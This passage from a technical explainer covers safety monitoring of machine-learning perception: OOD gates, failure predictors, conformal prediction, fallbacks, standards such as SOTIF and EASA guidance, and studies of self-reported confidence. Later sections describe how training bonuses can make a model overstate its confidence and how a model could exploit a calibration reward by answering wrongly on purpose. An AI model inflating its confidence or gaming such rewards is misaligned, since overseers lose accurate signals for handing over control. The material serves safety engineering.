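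Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together caught about half of the errors, and that their combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains. But together they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images was therefore only slightly lower than before. Adding the image statistics to the other two monitors caught more errors, but it also rejected so many correct answers that the error rate among accepted images didn't improve.

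The monitor on internal values was the most selective. The model had misjudged about 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the design-domain monitor and 21% for the image statistics. Both are barely above the overall error rate of 20%.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images. With the mildest Gaussian noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of them, and the monitor based on image statistics caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of all images. With medium frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6%, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. The detector was less likely to be wrong on the blurred images the monitor rejected than on the ones it accepted.

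The monitor on internal values caught only about 6% of the errors on images with strong noise. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out obviously corrupted images before they reach this monitor. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so others might perform better. Still, they conclude that the system rejects too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

### Radar images that are unfamiliar and easy

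Unfamiliar inputs can be about as easy to classify as familiar ones. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a classifier on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target. They added heavy noise to the training images because this improved accuracy on real radar images. They measured familiarity by the distance to the nearest training example in the latent space, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images.

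The table gives results for two of the 50 copies. A was the least accurate on the real images used for validation, and D was the most accurate.

| Test images | Copy | Flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | A | 66.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Simulated, no added noise | D | 90.6% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Real | A | 30.2% | 52.2% | 76.3% |
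| Real | D | 32.1% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | A | 87.7% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | D | 95.6% | 79.8% | 100% (5 images) |

The clean simulated images were unfamiliar because both copies had trained only on noisy ones, but both still classified most of them correctly. Copy A was right on 98.4% of the clean images and 95.7% of new noisy ones, and copy D on 93.5% and 96.1%. A distance measures how far an image lies from the training data, but it doesn't show whether the difference makes the image easier or harder to classify. Both copies flagged about nine in ten of the images taken from the steeper angle, yet one was right on 26% of all the images from that angle and the other on 81%.

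Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can't substitute for accuracy, and it clearly failed to estimate an error rate here. It was more useful for ranking individual answers. On the ordinary real images, all four of the copies they examined closely were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on the rest.

### Checking for the features a task needs

Another way to predict errors is to check whether the model has found what it needs in the image. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They described the network's features as combinations of at most eight directions from a learned set of 512. Their images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They counted a direction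 as content, such as a runway edge, if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and as style, such as a colour palette, if it was active mainly in one or two.

Their proposed system discards an answer if too few of the content features are present. They also call such an input out-of-model-scope, but they define the term by what the network has found in the image, whereas Guérin and colleagues define it by whether the answer is right.

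A simple classifier using 34 of the 512 directions distinguished crops with a runway from crops without any of its corners, with an AUROC of 0.96. This test didn't measure whether the classifier could predict wrong answers. A network may find every runway feature and still misplace a corner, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Likewise, if an umbrella activates the features of a pedestrian, a check for those features will accept it.

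Content features accounted for 82% of the weight behind the pretrained network's answers. They accounted for 80% in an otherwise identical network without pretraining, but that network's average error on the test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the pretrained one. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on content can't explain the difference in error.

### Learning from the model's own failures

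If engineers have labelled examples of the model's failures, they can train a second network to predict failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did this for YOLOv8, a general object detector, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. They then trained a network to compare the detector's features with those of DINO, a large pretrained image model, and to give unsafe images a low similarity score. Unlike the detector's own confidence scores, this network can catch missed pedestrians.

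The gate's threshold was set to reject 5% of safe validation images. On COCO photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of those in the images that the gate accepted. When each of three familiarity scores was used as the gate instead, the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in accepted images, hardly better than with no gate. The four combinations would lead us to expect this, because the test photographs were familiar and the detector still missed people in them.

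The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the familiarity scores were built without any examples of failures. A classifier trained on the same labels using only DINO's features is a fairer comparison, and it reached 69.1%.

The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar styles such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The gate raised the average share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2%, and a nearest-neighbour familiarity score raised it to 32.8%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives a figure of about 85% for both new styles and familiar photographs. A system relying on the gate would still miss most of the people in the unfamiliar images it accepted.

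### Choosing how many answers to accept

A model that can decline to answer makes what researchers call selective predictions. Engineers describe its performance with two numbers:

coverage = accepted answers / all answers

selective error = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

The 1,000 detections used earlier to calculate calibration error give this trade-off:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong accepted answers | Selective error |
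|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 240 | 24.0% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 195 | 21.7% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 90 | 15.0% |

Rejecting answers at random would leave the error at about 24% at any coverage. A perfect ranking would reach zero error at 76% coverage, since 760 of the 1,000 answers are right. Engineers can draw the same curve for a familiarity score, or for any combination of scores, and choose the score with the lowest error at the coverage they need.

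They can also derive a threshold from costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, C_error the cost of acting on a wrong answer and C_handover the cost of handing over. Accepting is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × C_error is less than C_handover, or

p > 1 − C_handover / C_error

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a handover, the system should accept answers with p above 0.95. This threshold works only if p is calibrated. The detections with a raw confidence of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, so accepting them would be, on average, three times as bad as handing them over.

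To include familiarity in p, Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, use the inequality

P(right) ≥ P(right | familiar) × P(familiar)

where every probability is for the given image. If the two factors are 0.95 and 0.60, the answer has at least a 57% chance of being right. The bound treats all answers on unfamiliar inputs as wrong, so it is pessimistic about the mascot. It also needs a probability that the frame is familiar, which a familiarity score alone doesn't provide.

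### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and limits how often the set leaves out the correct one. Engineers choose the permitted share of misses, α, and follow these steps:

1. For each of n withheld examples, compute a score of 1 minus the softmax value of the correct label. The score is high when the model gave the correct label little weight.
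2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new frame, include every label whose softmax value is at least 1 − q.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th score. If q is 0.70, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.30. The clear pedestrian crop, with values of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, gets the set {pedestrian}. The blurred crop at dusk, with 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, gets {pedestrian, cyclist}. The system can hand over control whenever a set has more than one label.

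The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the withheld examples and the new frame is equally probable. The new frame's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set leaves out the correct label only if that score is above the 950th withheld score, which puts it among the 50 highest ranks. The chance of this is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This limit holds even for a poor model, though its sets will tend to be larger.

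Independent frames from one source are exchangeable, but consecutive frames of video usually aren't. Summer frames used to set the threshold usually aren't exchangeable with winter frames from the road either, and the method can't detect such a change by itself. The umbrella's correct label, "background", has a softmax value of about 0.002, so the set is {pedestrian}, which doesn't trigger a handover. If a familiarity gate comes first, engineers should pass the withheld examples through the same gate, so that q applies to the frames the model will receive.

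Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over all inputs. Suppose 80% of crops come from daytime and their sets contain the correct label 99% of the time, while night-time sets do so only 79% of the time. The average is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.79 = 0.95

which meets the guarantee, although one night-time set in five is wrong. If half of the crops come from night-time in winter, the average falls to 0.89. Engineers can avoid this particular problem by computing a separate q for night-time crops. They can't do the same for every kind of street, weather and pedestrian, because each group needs its own withheld examples.

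The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the answers the system accepts. Suppose 700 of 1,000 frames get a single label and the other 300 get two. If all 50 misses fall among the single labels, the system is wrong on 7.1% of the answers it accepts.

### How many alarms are real

Most alarms were false in the earlier example of a gate that rejected 1% of familiar frames, and at the usual benchmark rate of 5% the problem is worse. Take 100,000 frames, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and a gate that again detects 80% of unfamiliar frames:

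real alarms = 0.80 × 100 = 80

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or 1.6%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the gate could reject only about 0.08% of familiar frames.

If the model fails on half of the unfamiliar frames, as assumed earlier, only about 40 of the 80 real alarms would prevent a failure. The system would hand over control 127 times for each failure it avoided.

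### A fallback that can fail

Whether those handovers are worthwhile depends on what happens next. Suppose the model also fails on one familiar frame in 100,000, as before, and treat each alarm as a separate handover. Without the gate, the 100,000 frames cause about 51 failures, nearly all on unfamiliar frames. With it, about 11 remain, plus any that the fallback causes:

| Failures per handover | Failures caused by the fallback | Total failures |
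|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 in 127 | 40 | 51 |
| 1 in 100 | 51 | 62 |

If the fallback fails once in 100 handovers, the system is safer without the gate. The fallback may fail even more often when it is needed most, because fog that makes a camera image unfamiliar could also obscure a backup camera's view or make it harder for a human driver to take over.

The best response depends on the cause of the alarm. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a backup sensor can help with a faulty camera but not with an overturned truck. If the object belongs to a class the model doesn't know, the system shouldn't count on the model giving a better answer later. The simplest checks don't use the model's labels. For example, a mobile robot can compare its braking distance with the distance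 to the nearest obstacle its laser detects, whatever the obstacle is.

Pohland and Tomlin compared ways for a simulated lunar vehicle to respond to astronauts and equipment absent from its training images. In one version, the vehicle backed up slightly and turned when the whole image received a low score. In another, the planner scored each region of the image and discarded only the paths that crossed unfamiliar regions. They report that using the scores led to far fewer collisions with unfamiliar obstacles than ignoring them, and that the regional scores were especially useful for reaching the goal efficiently. A car on a busy road is less free to back up and, like the surgical robot in Monroe's comments, may have no safe way to stop immediately.

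### Alarms in video

Alarms in video tend to come in runs, which affects both the number of handovers and what engineers can do about them. At 30 frames per second, 100,000 frames last just under an hour. If the 4,995 false alarms were independent, the system could make false handovers very rare by waiting for five alarms in a row. The chance that five given familiar frames all cause false alarms would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

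But a wet road or a low sun can make every frame look unfamiliar for several seconds. If the false alarms come in 50 runs of about 100 frames, each lasting 3.3 seconds, all 50 runs pass the five-frame test, and the system would hand over control about once a minute.

Missed detections come in runs too. The 100 unfamiliar frames might all show one umbrella as the car approaches it. If the network gives the umbrella the features of a pedestrian in the first frame, it will probably do so in the next 99. An 80% detection rate across many objects may therefore mean that the gate catches four objects in five and misses the fifth in every frame.

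Waiting for more frames also takes time. Five frames last a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. Engineers can shorten the wait for extreme scores and lengthen it for borderline ones. They can also require a higher familiarity score for the system to regain control than to keep it, so that scores near the threshold don't switch control back and forth. They have to tune and test these rules on whole drives, because shuffling the frames loses the order that the rules depend on.

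### SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete example of such a system and the safety case for its learned component. SMIRK is an emergency braking demonstrator that runs in an industry-grade driving simulator. A YOLO network detects pedestrians in the camera image, and an autoencoder checks whether the input resembles the training data.

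If a system like this ignores detections in the frames it rejects, it avoids needless braking when the network has mistaken an unfamiliar object for a pedestrian, but it may also fail to brake for a real pedestrian who looks unusual. Engineers therefore have to specify what the system does after rejecting a frame, as well as when it should reject one.

Borg and colleagues built their safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring learned components. Its stages cover the safety case's scope, the safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Verification must use data that has not influenced training in any way. The safety case covered a deliberately minimal set of operating conditions, but it still included 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

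They claim that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's learned component, but only under those conditions in the simulator. One of their main lessons was that synthetic data particularly limits the validity of negative examples, meaning images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only objects that someone has modelled, so testing there can't show how often other objects would fool the network or the autoencoder. They also found that the formula used to choose between trained models contains essential trade-offs, which the whole team has to agree on.

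### What road and aviation guidance asks for

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when every part works as intended but the system's abilities fall short, such as when the network misclassifies an umbrella as a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues described ISO 21448 while it was still a draft, and ISO published it later in 2022. In 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles.

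Under SOTIF, a manufacturer looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and changes the design if the risk is too high. It then tests the system on known hazardous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and estimates how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are. The process excludes deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues note that each manufacturer must decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough, so an engineer can't look up the required detection rate for a familiarity gate.

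The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance for learned systems that assist people or work alongside them. As Valentin and colleagues summarise it, developers should monitor the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Design-domain checks cover the input, and uncertainty estimates and consistency checks cover the output. Valentin and colleagues consider monitoring the internal representation the main gap, and their search for runway features is meant to fill it. Dario and colleagues add that EASA stresses the need to detect OOD inputs and recommends collecting training data that represents the specified operating conditions.

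Large passenger aircraft must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, testing is only one part of verification because it can't show that no errors remain. Engineers can also trace each line of conventional code to a requirement, but since they can't do this for a network's weights, EASA asks in its guidance for evidence from the data, the training process and monitoring in operation.

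## Why the signals are measured and not chosen by the model

Thresholds, fallbacks and safety cases are reliable only if the numbers they use are reliable. The proposal with the trusted backup controller assumes that people measure confidence and familiarity by comparing the model with data, and that the model doesn't set either number. Whether this is true depends on which number someone means, because people use "the model's confidence" for three different things.

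| Meaning | Example for the clear pedestrian crop | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| A value read from the model's outputs | A softmax value of 0.90 | The weights and the frame |
| A statistic that engineers fit | Answers near 0.90 were right on 82% of withheld crops | The withheld data and the engineers' method |
| A self-report, which the model outputs as an answer in its own right | A vision-language model writes "95% sure" | The weights, the frame and the wording of the question |

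Softmax values and self-reports both come from the network, and training can shape both. But a classifier's label and raw confidence come from the same logits. With three classes, the raw confidence is always at least one third, because the label is the class with the largest softmax value. A model with a separate confidence output can pair any label with any number from 0 to 1, so training has more freedom to raise or lower that number.

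The argument that the signals are measured has four premises:

1. Once engineers have frozen the weights, each score follows from the input.
2. People can find out what a score is worth only by comparing it with outcomes.
3. Training rewarded accurate probabilities on the training data.
4. A distance check that engineers fit separately sends no gradient back to the weights, so training never adjusted the features to pass it.

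Together, these premises imply that nothing in training or use adjusts the scores to make the gate accept more frames. The comparison with outcomes is the most important, because it can reveal inflated scores even if the other premises are false.

### What fixed weights rule out

A frozen pedestrian classifier can't raise its confidence to avoid an inconvenient handover, because its calculation uses only the current frame. But some perception models also use internal values saved from the previous frame, and a language model's input includes everything it has written so far, so earlier steps can affect later scores. The proposal clears the model's input memory after each task to prevent this. Language models also usually choose words at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same question might produce "80%" once and "95%" the next time.

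A fixed function can still be misleading. For example, it could return 0.99 for every crop. It could also return accurate confidence for simulated crops but 0.99 for crops from a real camera, if the two kinds look different. Engineers who tested a classifier like this only in the simulator would find nothing wrong.

### What a comparison with outcomes can correct

If training produces a classifier whose confidence is always 0.1 too high, engineers can use held-out data to correct it, for example by treating 0.80 as 0.70.

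This correction fails when exaggeration gives different cases the same number. Confidence can't exceed 1, so answers with a 90%, 95% or 100% chance of being right would all get a confidence of 1.00. If the three groups are the same size, engineers will find that answers at 1.00 are right 95% of the time, but they can't tell which answers are the least reliable.

The comparison also requires inputs with known outcomes. Engineers can check confidence on withheld frames because they have the labels, and they can check a familiarity score because they know which collection each test frame came from. They usually have neither piece of information for a new frame on the road.

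### How a small bonus changes the best report

Proper scoring rules make the true probability the best one to report, but a small extra reward is enough to change this. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q. Training rewards the model with minus the squared error, plus a bonus of b times the report. The expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² + bq

and its slope with respect to q is

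2(p − q) + b

The average score is highest when the reported confidence q equals p + b/2, where p is the chance that the answer is right and b is the size of the bonus. Without a bonus, the best report is p. With b = 0.2, the best report for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is 0.8, which scores −0.06 on average, compared with −0.07 for the accurate report of 0.7.

Such a bonus could arise unintentionally if human raters give higher marks to answers that sound sure. A team that penalises handovers during training could create a different kind of bonus, a fixed amount B for any report at or above the threshold t. If an answer's chance of being right is p, raising the report from p to t adds (t − p)² to the expected squared error, so the model scores better by reporting t whenever (t − p)² is less than B. With t = 0.95 and B = 0.01, the best report is 0.95 for every answer whose chance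 of being right is between 85% and 95%, so the threshold fails to separate these answers from more reliable ones.

A pedestrian classifier that learns only from labelled crops receives no bonus of either kind, so it is reasonable to assume that training rewarded accurate probabilities, but only on the training data. A network that memorises its labels can still become overconfident on new crops, as Guo and colleagues found, and the loss doesn't measure its confidence on objects absent from training, such as an umbrella.

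### Hints in exchange for low confidence

Engineers can also train a network to produce a separate confidence value, but the training data contain only correct labels, not correct confidence values. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) used an incentive instead. They compare it to an exam in which students can get hints for a small penalty, so the number of hints a student takes shows how unsure the student was.

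They add a second output to a classifier, which gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the software mixes the softmax values with the correct label:

p′ₖ = c × pₖ + (1 − c) × yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

−ln p′_correct − λ ln c

where λ sets the price of a hint. At c = 1 the network gets no hint and pays no penalty. As c approaches 0, it receives the whole answer, but the penalty grows without limit. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that without this penalty, the network could always output 0 and copy the label.

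For a given probability of the correct label, the loss is lowest at

c = λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p_correct)]

or at 1 if this formula gives more than 1. Take a blurred crop to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist. With λ = 0.1, the best c is 0.18. With λ = 1, the best c is 1, because hints now cost too much to be worthwhile. The label has a 50% chance of being right in both cases, so c is not a probability of being right. It depends on a price that people set.

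DeVries and Taylor found that c often converged to 1 for every example as training went on, which made it useless. The formula suggests why. With λ = 0.1, a hint lowers the total loss only if the network gives the correct label a probability below 0.91. A network that has nearly memorised its training set gives almost every correct label a higher probability.

Their remedy is a budget, β, for the average of −ln c. After each update, the software raises λ if the average is above β and lowers it if it is below. With β = 0.3, this keeps the geometric mean of c on the training examples near e^(−0.3), or 0.74, whatever the classifier's error rate. Budgets between 0.1 and 1.0, which correspond to means of about 0.90 and 0.37, made little difference to how well c detected unfamiliar images. The useful information was therefore in how c ranked the images, not in its overall level, which people had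 set by choosing β.

The method needed other adjustments. The network sometimes relied on the labels it received as hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, so DeVries and Taylor gave hints on only half of each batch. On small datasets, the network eventually classified every training example correctly and then began to give low confidence to easy examples, possibly in part because the budget requires some low values even when no errors remain. DeVries and Taylor distorted the training images heavily so that the network would still make some errors.

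With these changes, c detected unfamiliar images better than raw confidence in almost all the tests. Engineers could also choose the threshold for c without unfamiliar images, by using familiar images that the network misclassified. The incentive produced a useful score, but engineers still had to use test images to learn what a given value of c meant.

### Learning to report one's own ignorance

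*probly* (2026) describes evidential deep learning as a method in which a single network outputs, in one pass, a distribution over the class probabilities themselves. For two classes, the network can output two positive numbers that define this distribution. The pairs (1, 1) and (500, 500) both give an average of 0.5, but (1, 1) spreads the distribution evenly over every probability of "pedestrian" from 0 to 1, while (500, 500) concentrates it close to 0.5. The concentrated distribution suits the blurred crop at dusk, which is ambiguous but familiar, and the even one suits an object the network has never learned about.

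Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the usual losses don't teach a network to make this distinction. Labels give information about the probability of each class, but no observation gives the correct amount of uncertainty about that probability. A common approach is to score each probability θ in the distribution against the label y and average the results. With squared error, this average is

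average of (θ − y)² = (average of θ − y)² + variance of θ

The variance only adds to the loss, whichever label is correct. The even distribution has a variance of 1/12, so its loss is always 0.083 higher than that of a distribution concentrated entirely at 0.5. The loss is lowest when the network outputs complete certainty about the probability. If 7 of 10 indistinguishable crops show pedestrians, the best output is complete certainty that the probability is 0.7, and the best output is the same if 70,000 of 100,000 do. Bengs and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the log loss and other convex losses.

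The usual fix adds a term to the loss, equal to λ times a measure of how far the distribution is from the even one. Bengs and colleagues tested this fix by simulating tosses of a fair coin and finding the distribution with the lowest loss. The table shows that distribution's average uncertainty, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (the even distribution).

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
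|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

When λ is 0.1 or more, the uncertainty falls as the tosses accumulate, as it should, but the tosses don't show which row is right. At λ = 0.1, a biased coin that came up heads 5% of the time gave nearly the same figures after 1,000 tosses as the fair coin, although that many tosses determine the biased coin's rate of heads more than twice as precisely.

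Bengs and colleagues also proved that too small a λ always produces complete certainty, and too large a λ leaves uncertainty that no amount of data removes. They acknowledged that some values in between might avoid both problems. Engineers could reduce λ as the data grow, but then they would again be controlling the uncertainty from outside the model. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper scoring rule for such distributions. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues found that the resulting scores may rank one input as more uncertain than another but have no meaningful absolute level.

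Some researchers accept this and use the scores anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) reports the view that evidential learning is a useful heuristic and shouldn't be treated as an exact measure. It describes combining a penalty on concentrated distributions with early stopping, which ends training before the uncertainty disappears. Others train the network to reproduce the disagreement within an ensemble, as *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (2026) describes. This gives the network a definite target, but the network also learns the ensemble's mistakes, such as agreement on the wrong label for an umbrella.

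A more fundamental solution is to collect different data. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes getting two independent labels for each input and training the model to predict the pair. For example, a classifier might give every crop in two groups a 50% probability of "pedestrian". In the first group, the crops are so blurred that annotators choose "pedestrian" or "cyclist" at random. In the second, the crops are clear, and half show pedestrians and half show cyclists, but the classifier hasn't learned to tell them apart. Half of the single labels are "pedestrian" in both groups, but two annotators disagree on half of the blurred crops and on none of the clear ones.

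During training, the model may see one annotator's label before it predicts the other's. This label doesn't help with a blurred crop, so the prediction should stay at 50%, but with a clear crop it should move to nearly 0% or 100%. The size of the change indicates how much the model had left to learn. *Experts Don't Cheat* proves that a model with calibrated predictions for pairs gives reliable limits on the true probabilities. The method needs a second label for each example, and the guarantee holds only if the pairs come from the kind of input that the model will receive.

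*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that researchers still lack principled ways to check whether such distributions reflect a model's real uncertainty, and proposes a new form of calibration to do so. All these replies use something beyond the single labels: a penalty, an ensemble, a second annotator or a separate test.

### What stated confidence is based on

People can ask a language or vision-language model how sure it is, but the answers are often poor. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of the models' probabilities over possible next words was a much better guide to which answers were right than the confidence they stated.

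In larger models, stated confidence can have a real internal basis. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which answered short factual questions and then chose a confidence category. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. When they replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at a single position just after the answer recovered part of the lost confidence.

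Kumaran and colleagues also moved the activations at this position from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence in a different answer, and those from a high-confidence answer raised it. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically while producing it, stores the result and retrieves it when someone asks. The stored activations also explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not explain.

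A model's stated confidence can have an internal basis and still be inaccurate. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small language models that push stated confidence up. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers substituted the correct one and compared the activations. They focused on cases where the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

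Most of the effect came from a small set of components in the middle and later layers, and these were largely the same across three sets of questions. Removing less than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated about three quarters of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Adjusting the activations of ten components, with the best of several settings, reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 on one set of questions.

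For the other model, Llama-3.2-3B, the setting with the lowest calibration error (an ECE of 0.018) had a worse Brier score than a setting with an ECE of 0.063, so the best-calibrated reports weren't the most informative. The results still show that fixed weights don't prevent misreporting, because the tendency to overstate confidence was in the weights themselves. Finding it required comparing the reports with correct answers.

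### Rewarding calibrated reports

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to earn a higher reward for its answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for calibration:

reward = r − (q − r)²

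where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best report is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict.

Small changes to the reward would undo this. If training rewarded only calibration, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may learn to exploit such a reward. Log loss has the same problem even when right answers earn an extra 1, because the 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average and the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0.

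The language model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs had been removed, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares several kinds of confidence on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets.

| Model and source of the confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
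|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, self-report | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers, self-report | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for right answers, probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded for right answers, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration, self-report | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

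The calibration reward worked very well on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other questions, it still gave the best results, but stated confidence differed from observed accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that such training provides the right incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration, and that engineers still have to check it on held-out data.

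For the model rewarded only for right answers, the usefulness of a confidence score depended heavily on where the score came from. On HotpotQA, the model's self-reports couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities of the words in its answers did so better than any other method in the table. Those probabilities were badly calibrated, which engineers could correct with held-out data from the same source. The same correction wouldn't fix the self-reports, because recalibrating scores doesn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

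Later methods use more than one self-reported confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains vision-language models to state one confidence for their description of the image and another for their reasoning, and combines the two. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning process as well as in its answer. If these numbers reflected the particular description or chain of reasoning, engineers could use them to tell whether a mistake was more likely in the model's perception or its reasoning.

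Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a vision-language model's stated confidence depends on its description of the image and its final answer. They gave the model an image, a question and its own written response, then replaced either the description or the answer in that response. In the original model, Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the description barely changed stated confidence in about 40% of comparisons. After training with VL-Calibration, it barely changed confidence in 82% to 90%. Replacing the answer barely changed confidence in 58% to 72% of comparisons before the training and in 78% to 89% after it.

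The researchers also hid parts of the response from the model. Its confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the response, up to three quarters, but rose when they hid all of it. Confidence didn't fall consistently after phrases such as "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of the trained model's responses. A larger model trained in the same way had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.081, yet its average confidence was higher when it couldn't read its own response.

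A model could get such a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question. It could still see the image and question during these tests, so it may have judged their difficulty directly. Its reports could then be useful on average but wouldn't show that it had just mistaken a cyclist for a pedestrian. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence depended strongly on the answer it gave, but they tested it on short answers without written reasoning. Engineers can't assume that either result applies to their model.

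### A distance check on frozen features

Self-reports are the weakest case for the claim that people measure the signals. A distance check on a frozen network is one of the strongest. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, describes a version that changes the confidence directly. He trains a small additional network on the frozen features and replaces the softmax with

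pᵢ = (2 + q)^(d × zᵢ) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d × zⱼ)

where zᵢ are the additional network's logits. To find q, the software goes through the training examples from nearest to farthest and counts how many in a row have the same predicted label as the new input and were classified correctly. The value of d ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as the distance to the nearest training example grows, judged against the distances for withheld examples.

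If the patio umbrella has logits of 6, 1 and 0 but is farther from the training data than any withheld example was, then d = 0 and each class gets a probability of one third. The ordinary softmax would give "pedestrian" 0.99. The underlying classifier can't have learned to avoid this check, because its weights were already fixed when the engineers added it. Schmaltz also describes a version that trains the underlying language model with the new formula, so the check does send a gradient back to the model.

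The classifier still influences these measurements, because it produces the features. Engineers choose the formula, the reference data and the threshold, but training determines which frames have similar features. If feature collapse gives the umbrella the features of a pedestrian, q and d will both be high and the umbrella will pass the check. This can happen even if training does not reward fooling the check.

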